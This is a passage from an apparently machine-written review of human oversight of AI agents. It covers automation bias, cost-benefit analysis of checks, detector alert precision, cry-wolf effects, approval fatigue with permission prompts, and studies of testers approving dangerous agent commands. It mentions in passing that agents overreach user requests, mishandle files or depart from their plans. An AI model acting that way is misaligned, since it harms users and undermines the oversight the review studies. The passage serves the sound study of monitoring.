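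Visible failures may have made people more careful for a short time, but the evidence comes from small groups. As described earlier, people resolved 50% of silent defects straight after a visible failure, and 9.1% when there was one correct task in between. The first group had only 12 people and the second had six. Two more successes in the second group would have raised its rate to 27%. Across all tasks, people resolved about 39% of silent defects before they had met a visible failure and 40% afterwards. The experiment gives a reason to study how long such caution lasts, but it can't supply a figure for a training course or a work schedule.

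### Plans as proxies

Outside the laboratory, developers choose what to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Many reviewed the agent's work by reading its short plan instead of a large amount of code, assuming that the agent had done what the plan said. One developer said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between."

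This shortcut can fail if the agent departs from the plan. It can also fail if the agent follows the plan but the plan leaves out the one detail that is wrong, such as the account number in a payment prompt.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They trusted the agent more when they knew less, for example when it used a programming library they had never worked with. This is understandable, because they lacked the knowledge to check the work, but it means scrutiny may be weakest where errors are hardest for the person to see. One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked.

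Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that people settle for good-enough review because agents produce too much for anybody to examine fully, and they do not regard these habits as laziness. Their interviews show which shortcuts developers used, but not how many errors those shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' company. Most participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, for which light review may be more sensible than for a job lasting several hours.

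### When a check pays for itself

If light review is often sensible, much of what researchers call complacency may be a reasonable use of time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of. The four studies that found no bias all used experts doing realistic work. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no incentive to check.

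A simple calculation shows when checking is worth its cost. Suppose that one action in 500 is harmful, and that a check takes a minute of a clerk's time at $20 an hour, or about $0.33. If a check catches half of the harmful actions, it prevents harm once in 1,000 times on average. When a harmful action costs H dollars, checking pays if

(1/500) × (1/2) × H > $0.33

which means that H must be more than about $333. On these figures, the clerk should check a $4,000 payment and let a $40 one go. If she also blocks 1% of the good payments by mistake, and each costs $5 to sort out, the break-even point rises to about $383.

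So a clerk who checks a few large payments carefully and approves the rest unchecked may be doing her job well. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described something similar, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. But the calculation cannot justify every unchecked action, because it requires numbers that operators seldom have and treats each action as independent.

The error rate is the hardest number to get. Suppose the clerk checks 500 payments and finds nothing wrong. If her checks catch only half of the harmful ones, she would still have about a 5% chance of finding none when 1.2% of payments were harmful, six times the rate assumed above. At that rate, checking would be worth its cost for any harm above about $56. Clerks who check lightly learn even less, because a silent error leaves no sign that they were wrong to trust the agent. Occasional thorough checks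 of randomly chosen actions would therefore be useful even if they found nothing, because they would help measure the error rate. An update to the agent or a new kind of task could make the old measurements useless.

Errors may also come in groups. The agent's false note affects every later payment to the same supplier. If the payments are $300 a month, each is too small to justify a check on its own, but they add up to $3,600 a year. Catching the first one is worth far more than $300, provided the clerk also corrects the note.

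A check on an agent may fail for the same reason as the agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, but two agents that read the same false note would agree on the same false account. If each agent is wrong one time in 500 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in 250,000. If half of one agent's errors also occur in the other, both will be wrong one time in 1,000.

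Comparing several models can still help. In a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three different families of models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The rating models had a fair chance of spotting the errors because the researchers had planted them, but a mistake that all the models made could get a green light.

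The calculation also assumes that whoever pays for the check suffers the harm. Skipping the check saves the office a minute of the clerk's time, but the supplier may wait weeks for its money. Similarly, a developer's silent defect may overcharge customers who have never heard of the agent. If 90% of the harm falls on other people and the office counts only its own losses, its break-even point rises from $333 to $3,333. Skipping a check on a $2,000 payment would then be reasonable for the office but wasteful overall.

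The older evidence that holding operators accountable reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the experiment. It may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

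## Alerts and false alarms

A clerk who can't check every payment could let software choose which ones to check. A detector, which may be a set of rules or a second AI model, scores each action the agent proposes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. An alert's usefulness depends on how well the detector distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones, where its threshold is, and how common harmful actions are.

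### The share of true alerts

Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the rest. That makes 9 true alerts and 49.5 false ones, about 58 in all, and only 15% of them are true. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of actions that are harmful, and H and F are the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, then

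PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

A detector like this can still save a lot of work. At a minute per check, the clerk would spend about an hour on the alerts and could find nine false payments. Checking all 1,000 payments would take nearly 17 hours and could find only one more. But if one action in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 560 of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

Moving the threshold also changes the share of true alerts. The table varies only the threshold and keeps the detector's sensitivity (d′) at 2.93, as in the example.

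| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 7 | 8 | 46% |
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 99% | 27% | 10 | 272 | 4% |

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

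Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested different thresholds on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, a Claude model rated the risk of the others from 0 to 100, and any action at or above the threshold would wait for a person. Catching every dangerous action required flagging about 100% of the safe ones. A threshold of 10 flagged 88% of the safe actions, and a threshold of 35 flagged 26%.

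These rates are probably worse than an office would see, because Turan chose hard cases, such as disguised destructive commands and harmless deletions that look alarming. The set also has a far higher share of dangerous actions than ordinary work. Turan judged that 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, so if a detector flagged every action, 66% of its alerts would be true. If only one action in 100 were harmful, 1% of its alerts would be true.

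It isn't always clear which alerts are false. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance on it, which means relaxing when the system is silent. A clerk complies when she investigates every flagged payment, and relies on the system when she lets the unflagged payments go while she does other work. False alarms should weaken her compliance, because she learns that an alert often means nothing, and misses should weaken her reliance, because she learns that silence doesn't mean a payment is safe.

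The experiments support this only in part. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people flew simulated missions while watching gauges for system failures. An aid that gave false alarms hurt their monitoring of the gauges, while an aid that missed failures hurt their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep looking at the gauges themselves. In a later experiment by Dixon and colleagues, with aids that were right 60% of the time, misses affected only reliance but false alarms affected both responses. People with the aid that gave false alarms also did worse at a tracking task than people with no aid.

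A false alarm is hard to overlook, which may be why it damages trust in the whole system. Yet student pilots in a study by Wickens and Colcombe did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. Designers therefore can't assume that one type of error is always worse for the operator.

Schuler combined data from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, one of them with an imperfect aid. For each percentage point by which the share of alerts that were true rose, people followed alerts without checking about 0.74 points more often. The corresponding figure for silence was 0.89, not significantly different. People also checked alerts more often when fewer of them were true. When less than about 70% were true, people were more likely to check an alert than to follow it blindly, though only three articles had data on checking.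 A clerk who behaved this way would check most alerts from a detector whose alerts were true 15% of the time, as the office would want.

Her reliance may be the bigger worry. In the example, the detector raises no alert for about 941 actions, and only one of them is harmful, so it is reasonable for her to relax. Misses will be rare, and she may not find out about them. If the detector checks each payment against the agent's own notes, the false account number will match the false note and there will be no alert. The detector's good record on other payments would make her less likely to check this one herself.

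### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people may respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after work by Breznitz in 1984. Schuler summarizes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues studied the effect with a simulated chemical plant. They kept the alarm's sensitivity and threshold fixed and varied how often faults occurred, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

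When participants could not check an alarm, most responded to nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all. Participants ignored nearly all alarms only when half or fewer were true. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when the researchers made the other task more demanding. So a low share of true alerts does less damage if operators have both a way to check alerts and the time to do it.

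Ignoring the alerts would be a harmful policy for the invoice office. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a needless correction, as in the earlier example, denying all 58 flagged payments without checking them does 49.5 units of harm and prevents 900. Still, the clerk feels every interruption, while the supplier may suffer most of the harm from a false payment.

Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower and no less likely to respond to true ones. The controllers were watching the traffic anyway and often acted before the alert sounded. A clerk who has left an agent to pay the invoices isn't watching,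 and so depends more on alerts. The study also compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. The share of false alerts can be much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 such alerts false over 11 months in one West African system.

### The 70% cut-off

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how often an aid must be right to be better than no aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports that Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one, usually 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a plausible range of 63% to 77%.

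Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with a plausible range of 39% to 72%. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group that used very similar flying tasks, and without those studies the analysis would have found no cut-off. It also found no reliable link between the share of true alerts and the benefit of an aid. In one visual search experiment, an aid helped people even though only 23% of its alerts were true.

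A larger problem for agents is that "right 70% of the time" counts every harmless action the detector doesn't flag as a correct judgment. On that measure, the detector in the example is 95% reliable, although 85% of its alerts are false. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99% reliable. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed their test when they counted the pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed when they excluded those pairs. When harm is rare, an office would learn more from the hit rate and the share of alerts that are true than from overall reliability.

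People can make poor decisions even with a good detector. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received judgements from an aid with a sensitivity of 3, about the same as in the example, along with an estimate of its certainty. They used the aid so poorly that a person and the aid worked together less efficiently than two people do.

### Alarm loads at work

*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) recorded 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in an intensive care unit over 31 days, or about one per bed every 88 seconds. Staff acted on 5% of them. That figure only approximates the share of true alarms, because a real change that needs no treatment can trigger an alarm, and staff can fail to act on an alarm that matters.

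Alarm loads differ widely between units. The hospital above had about 980 monitor alarms per bed per day, while the four units in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) averaged between 123 and 157. Differences in equipment, settings and counting methods could all contribute to this gap, so one unit's figure is a poor guide to another's.

Many hospital alarms have simple causes. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), loose heart electrodes and oxygen probes set off 44% of the alarms. The study classed 42% of its low-oxygen alarms as momentary, and suggests that a short delay before an alarm sounds may reduce the number more effectively than changing the threshold.

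There is less evidence that staff respond better when there are fewer alarms. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (2024) cites research in which alarm management standards reduced unnecessary alarms, but that reduction doesn't show whether staff catch more emergencies. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) followed two units that trained nurses and let them set alarm thresholds for individual patients, which physicians had previously done. The share of alarms that drew any visible reaction, even a glance, rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. Most nurses said they felt more confident. But the study was not designed to measure whether the number of alarms fell, so it can't show whether fewer alarms would have changed the response.

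Security analysts, who sort through alerts about possible intrusions, face a similar problem. Turan treats their alert fatigue as well established but gives no figures from working teams on how many alerts they receive or what share are false. The hospital figures are a poor substitute because an attacker can deliberately set off false alerts to hide a real one.

### Designing alerts for the invoice agent

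The office could change how many alerts the clerk gets and how they arrive. For most of these choices, the evidence comes from people using other kinds of automation.

| Design choice | Applied to the invoice agent | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Graded likelihood | Label each alert "likely" or "possible" | Simulated tracking and radar tasks; not AI agents |
| Grouping | Send one alert for all payments to the same new account | Counting rules for hospital alarms; not AI agents |
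| Priority | Use red for a payment that nobody can recall and yellow for a missing order number | Practice in hospitals; not AI agents |
| Wording | "Of 100 alerts like this, about 15 are false payments" | Physicians and simulated combat; not AI agents |
| Timing | Alert the clerk before the payment leaves the bank | Drivers watching road videos; not AI agents |
| Whether the agent waits | Hold the flagged payment until the clerk decides | Turan's coding-agent actions, with simulated reviewers |

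Graded alerts show how likely a problem is, which plain alerts do not. If the detector in the example had two thresholds, at the 70% and 90% levels, it would raise about 15 "likely" alerts, of which 46% would be true, and 43 "possible" ones, of which 5% would be true. A busy clerk could check the "likely" alerts first. Experiments have found limited benefits so far. Schuler describes a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues, with only six participants, in which four-level alerts improved on plain ones only when people's main task was difficult. A later radar experiment found that graded alerts changed people's thresholds and where they looked, but not their sensitivity. The traffic-light ratings that helped physicians in the trial described earlier were also a graded signal, but they rated a chatbot's advice, which no agent was acting on.

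Priority differs from likelihood because it depends on how much harm an error would do. A possible error in a $40,000 payment may deserve attention before a nearly certain error of $40. The four units in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* had eight to ten yellow alarms for every red one, so the red ones could stand out. Red alerts would not stand out in the office if it marked every payment red.

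Grouping alerts reduces interruptions when many have one cause. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) counts at most one alarm per patient in each eight-hour block. It also compares detectors at the same number of alarms per bed per day, to see which flags more of the observations that precede an emergency. An office could likewise decide how many alerts its clerk has time to check and choose the detector that finds the most false payments within that number. If the alerts are grouped, however, the clerk might check one harmless payment and clear the whole batch.

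The wording matters because people find it hard to work out the share of alerts that are true (the PPV). Schuler reports a study in which 48 physicians had to calculate this kind of figure for medical tests. They got it right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as counts of people. In a combat simulation, participants relied on an aid more appropriately when the researchers told them its PPV. In a flight task, telling people an aid's hit rate did not improve their performance. This makes sense because a clerk looking at an alert needs to know how often such alerts are true, and a hit rate of 90% could easily mislead her. The alert should also point to what looks wrong, such as a changed account number.

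Earlier alerts give people more time but are more often false. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, had young drivers watch real road videos and indicate which side a hazard was on. When a beep came half a second before the hazard, they responded on average 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard began together. Accuracy fell by about 3% with the early beep. Every video in this experiment contained a hazard, so no beep was false, but Song and Wolfe expect earlier warnings in real cars to bring more false alarms. Similarly, in the office, an alert when the agent first reads a new account number gives the clerk days to telephone the supplier, but it will also sound for suppliers who really have changed banks.

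Timing matters much less if the agent waits for an answer, because a late one only delays the payment. But holding every flagged payment would delay about 50 good ones in each 1,000. The office could hold only the 15 "likely" ones and send a notice about the rest, but two false payments would then go out unless the clerk read the notices in time.

Agent products still make little use of such grading. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 production systems and found that, as of April 2026, none used risk-adaptive screening, which requires more approval for riskier actions.

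## Approval fatigue, habituation and tired operators

Most agent products ask for approval of trivial and serious actions in the same way, so one user may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to look at each prompt less carefully as prompts accumulate. It can occur even in users who are not tired.

### Four causes

One cause is habituation: Amira barely glances at a prompt because it looks like all the others. Another is mental fatigue, which builds up over hours of demanding work and affects everything she does, including how she reads unfamiliar prompts. If she slept badly or is working at three in the morning, she may do poorly from the first prompt. She may also have learned to expect no harm after approving hundreds of prompts without any. This expectation is a version of the prevalence effect, and it is partly reasonable.

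| Cause | Observation that would point to it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Scrutiny recovers as soon as the prompt looks different, without any rest | Fewer prompts, and a different look for risky ones |
| Mental fatigue | Scrutiny recovers after a rest, and other work had also suffered | Breaks and shorter periods of review |
| Sleep loss or time of day | People do badly from the first prompt of a shift, especially at night | Sleep, and no critical approvals in the small hours |
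| Learned expectation | Rested people approve unfamiliar-looking prompts too, until they meet some harmful ones | Removing harmless prompts, and planting test cases with feedback |

An office could test why its clerks approve false payments by dividing them into four groups after 50 approval prompts. One group carries on, the second rests for 20 minutes, the third gets a redesigned prompt, and the fourth is shown several planted false payments and then told which they were. Every clerk then reviews a new false payment. The results would need careful interpretation, because a rest also gives habituation time to fade and a redesigned prompt may relieve boredom.

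Sleep loss most clearly affects simple attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) found a large increase in lapses of attention but only a small, statistically unclear effect on the accuracy of reasoning. A sleepy clerk may therefore miss a false payment mainly because she doesn't look at it properly.

### The study of 1,053 testers

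In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts so far. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

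Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

This steep decline explains few of the misses. If all the testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Even among testers who had answered 50 prompts, about 83 of every 95 misses would still have happened at the early rate.

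So most testers approved the command before the session could have worn them down. Some may not have understood it, or may have assumed a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Others may have brought a habit from their own work. Somebody who has clicked "allow" thousands of times in the past year is already used to such prompts when the session starts, so early approvals don't rule out habituation or learned expectation built up over months.

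The study has other limits. Anthropic published it in an announcement that its automated reviewer would become the default in Claude Code, so the company had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers' own files were never at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late, and can't show whether any one person got worse. Anthropic doesn't report placing the command at random. If it came later for people who clicked through prompts quickly, some of the decline could be due to differences between the testers.

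The number of prompts and the time spent working also rise together during a session, so it's impossible to separate habituation from mental fatigue using these figures. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts that testers refused), so it's unclear whether testers lost sensitivity or raised their threshold for refusing. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts early on, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.93. If they still refused 3% later, their sensitivity fell to about 0.24, which means they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if they refused only 0.5% later, their sensitivity hadn't changed, and they had only become more reluctant to refuse anything.

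Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, found the basic result easy to believe and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in the content an agent reads. Independent researchers should also check the result on human approvals, ideally by randomizing when the dangerous command appears and counting refusals of harmless commands.

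### How people use permission prompts

Data from real use are consistent with inattention but cannot prove it. The approval rate in Claude Code rose from 93%, as reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, to the later 97%. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts. General tiredness would presumably affect both, so the gap suggests that the low rejection rate for prompts has more to do with the prompts themselves. The comparison isn't clean, however, because people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, while most individual commands are harmless.

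Many users avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code, which is nearly as permissive. Sixty-two percent had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. These users may have made one deliberate choice while fully alert. A break would not help them, because they no longer have a prompt to read.

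*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the action would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show the code inside the script, so even a well-rested operator could not judge it from the prompt. These reports come from people whose files an agent had already damaged, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

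People report handling prompts in very different ways. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading every request and approving it by hand as "exhausting", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In the smaller study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they click "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

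Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% also said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's testers, 86% of whom approved a dangerous command that they had no reason to expect. The two groups were different, but a simpler explanation may be that people have to read a request to notice that it is unexpected, so someone who has stopped reading can sincerely report being careful with unexpected requests and still miss most of them.

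Some people are careful with one part of an agent's work and careless with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Tiredness alone doesn't explain well why someone would read code line by line but approve commands without checking them. These developers may think the danger is in the code. If so, they need to learn what a command can do without leaving any trace there.

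### Habituation to security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they viewed warnings on five consecutive working days. The brain's response to the warnings declined with repetition, as it typically does for repeated images, and people's eyes moved over the warnings less. Attention partly recovered between days. It declined much less for warnings that changed their appearance than for warnings that always looked the same.

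The researchers also ran a three-week field experiment to test whether people behave less safely as their brain response to warnings weakens. Participants installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

Habituation partly fades overnight, which matters for the four-group test described above. An operator who does better on Tuesday morning than on Monday afternoon may be less tired or less habituated. Changing the prompt's appearance mid-session distinguishes fatigue from habituation better than a night's rest does.

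People still heed some warnings despite habituation. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious sites, but about 70% of its warnings about faulty security certificates. The design of the warnings and people's experience of false alarms probably both contributed to this difference.

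Applying these results to agents takes some caution, because the phone users saw a warning only when they installed an app, while a coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. People may get used even to a prompt whose colours keep changing. An agent's prompt also already varies, since the same frame contains a different command each time. According to Wang and colleagues, most production prompts show the raw command on a single line. A new frame might get Amira to look at that line again, but it would not help her understand it.

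### The dispute over decision fatigue

A popular explanation for careless approvals is that every decision uses up some mental resource, so people decide worse as they go on. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence, from 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

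Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they won less often regardless of when their case was heard. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, argued that because favourable rulings took longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with quick refusals. His simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings without any change in judgement.

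Large replications have also found little support for the theory behind the study, ego depletion, which is the proposed loss of self-control after earlier effort. Early experiments reported a sizeable effect. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues repeated one of them in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories, again with no clear evidence that it was real. A third project, by Dang and colleagues in the same year, did find an effect across 12 laboratories, but only of about 0.10. The tasks in these experiments lasted minutes, so the results don't rule out a decline over a long working day.

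A more relevant test is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), which studied staff who make similar judgements all day as they assess callers to a national medical advice line. The researchers predicted that tired staff would fall back on their own usual judgement and would rate cases as more urgent. The data favoured no change over either prediction. The study can't exclude a weaker effect, or one that appears only in certain jobs.

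On this evidence, an office has little reason to believe that the number of decisions alone will ruin a clerk's judgement. Even if the parole study were right, the office could not use it to predict which mistake a tired clerk would make. Tired judges supposedly chose the easier option, which for them was to refuse, but most people who supervise agents find it easier to approve, because refusing means explaining why or doing the work themselves.

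### Surveys of people who supervise AI

People report that supervising AI tires them. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Work that required a high level of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue, and that those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

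The survey relies on people's own ratings from a single period, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may be given more AI systems to oversee. Higher reported effort may also reflect careful work, since a clerk who reads every prompt will probably report more effort than one who approves them all without looking. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt this fatigue, but the survey did not measure whether they missed more of the AI's errors.

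Agents can reduce developers' workload and still tire them. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents had reduced their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) argues that repeatedly judging and refining AI suggestions is tiring, though it draws partly on magazine articles and blog posts. By contrast, *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a longitudinal study by Vella and Blincoe in which developers generally felt that AI coding assistants lightened their mental load. An assistant that suggests code needs less supervision than an agent that runs commands, so both findings could be right.

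### Breaks, rotation and fewer decisions

Breaks have the most evidence behind them, though little of it concerns detecting an AI system's errors. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks made people feel more energetic and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation. They had no reliable effect on performance overall, though longer breaks within that range helped more. Mackworth found a stronger effect in his clock experiment, where half an hour's rest restored detection, but his volunteers had a duller task and a longer break.

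Working hours also affect whether people follow rules. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, tracked hand-washing by more than 4,000 hospital staff. Compliance fell by almost 9 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift and was higher after longer periods off work. Hand-washing is a fair comparison for a check that an operator knows how to do but skips, because it requires no difficult judgement.

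Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks for people who oversee agents, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. Their position paper includes no trials. Unlike breaks, rotation requires a new reviewer to find out what the agent has already done and why. It also doesn't help the many people who supervise their own agents and have nobody to hand over to.

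An office could try to schedule breaks for when a clerk's attention starts to fade. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or planting known errors and sending people on a break when they miss one. Faster reviews don't necessarily indicate fatigue, since practice also makes people faster. Planted errors measure detection directly, but they mostly improve detection of the kinds of target that people have seen planted, as Becker and colleagues found with visual search. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

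Reducing the number of prompts addresses both habituation and learned expectation, provided that the harmless prompts are removed first. Wang and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act without asking, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set its boundaries correctly. With that reduction, a user who would have answered 100 prompts answers 16. If the rates from the 1,053 testers applied, the share of dangerous commands the user catches would rise from 5% to 17% at best. Fewer prompts can therefore prevent the worst of the decline, but the user would still miss most of the dangerous commands that reach them.

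Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer prompts can coincide with weaker protection. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group (plausible range 8 to 32).

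The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The groups' screens and procedures differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the difference in results. But approval fatigue is unlikely to explain those 133 approvals, because there were so few prompts in the whole session.

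The design of the standing permission may matter more than the number of prompts. An "Always Allow" button usually covers everything a tool can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a version that covers only a limited set of actions, such as changes inside one folder. People using this version chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as people using the ordinary one. In the invoice office, "always allow payments to accounts that the supplier has confirmed" would remove most of Amira's prompts and keep the ones about new accounts.

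Better job design might also keep operators interested in the task. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which 12 participants checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Different participants said the work left them bored, tired or feeling useless. They preferred looking for borderline cases in which a student might wrongly fail. One group designed a screen with reminders to take breaks, and two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because the buttons led them back to regrading everything. Nobody has tested whether these designs help people catch more errors. The office couldn't remove the button for an irreversible payment that has to wait for an answer, but it could fill the rest of Amira's day with more varied work, such as telephoning suppliers about the doubtful accounts.

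## Situation awareness and the time it takes to step in

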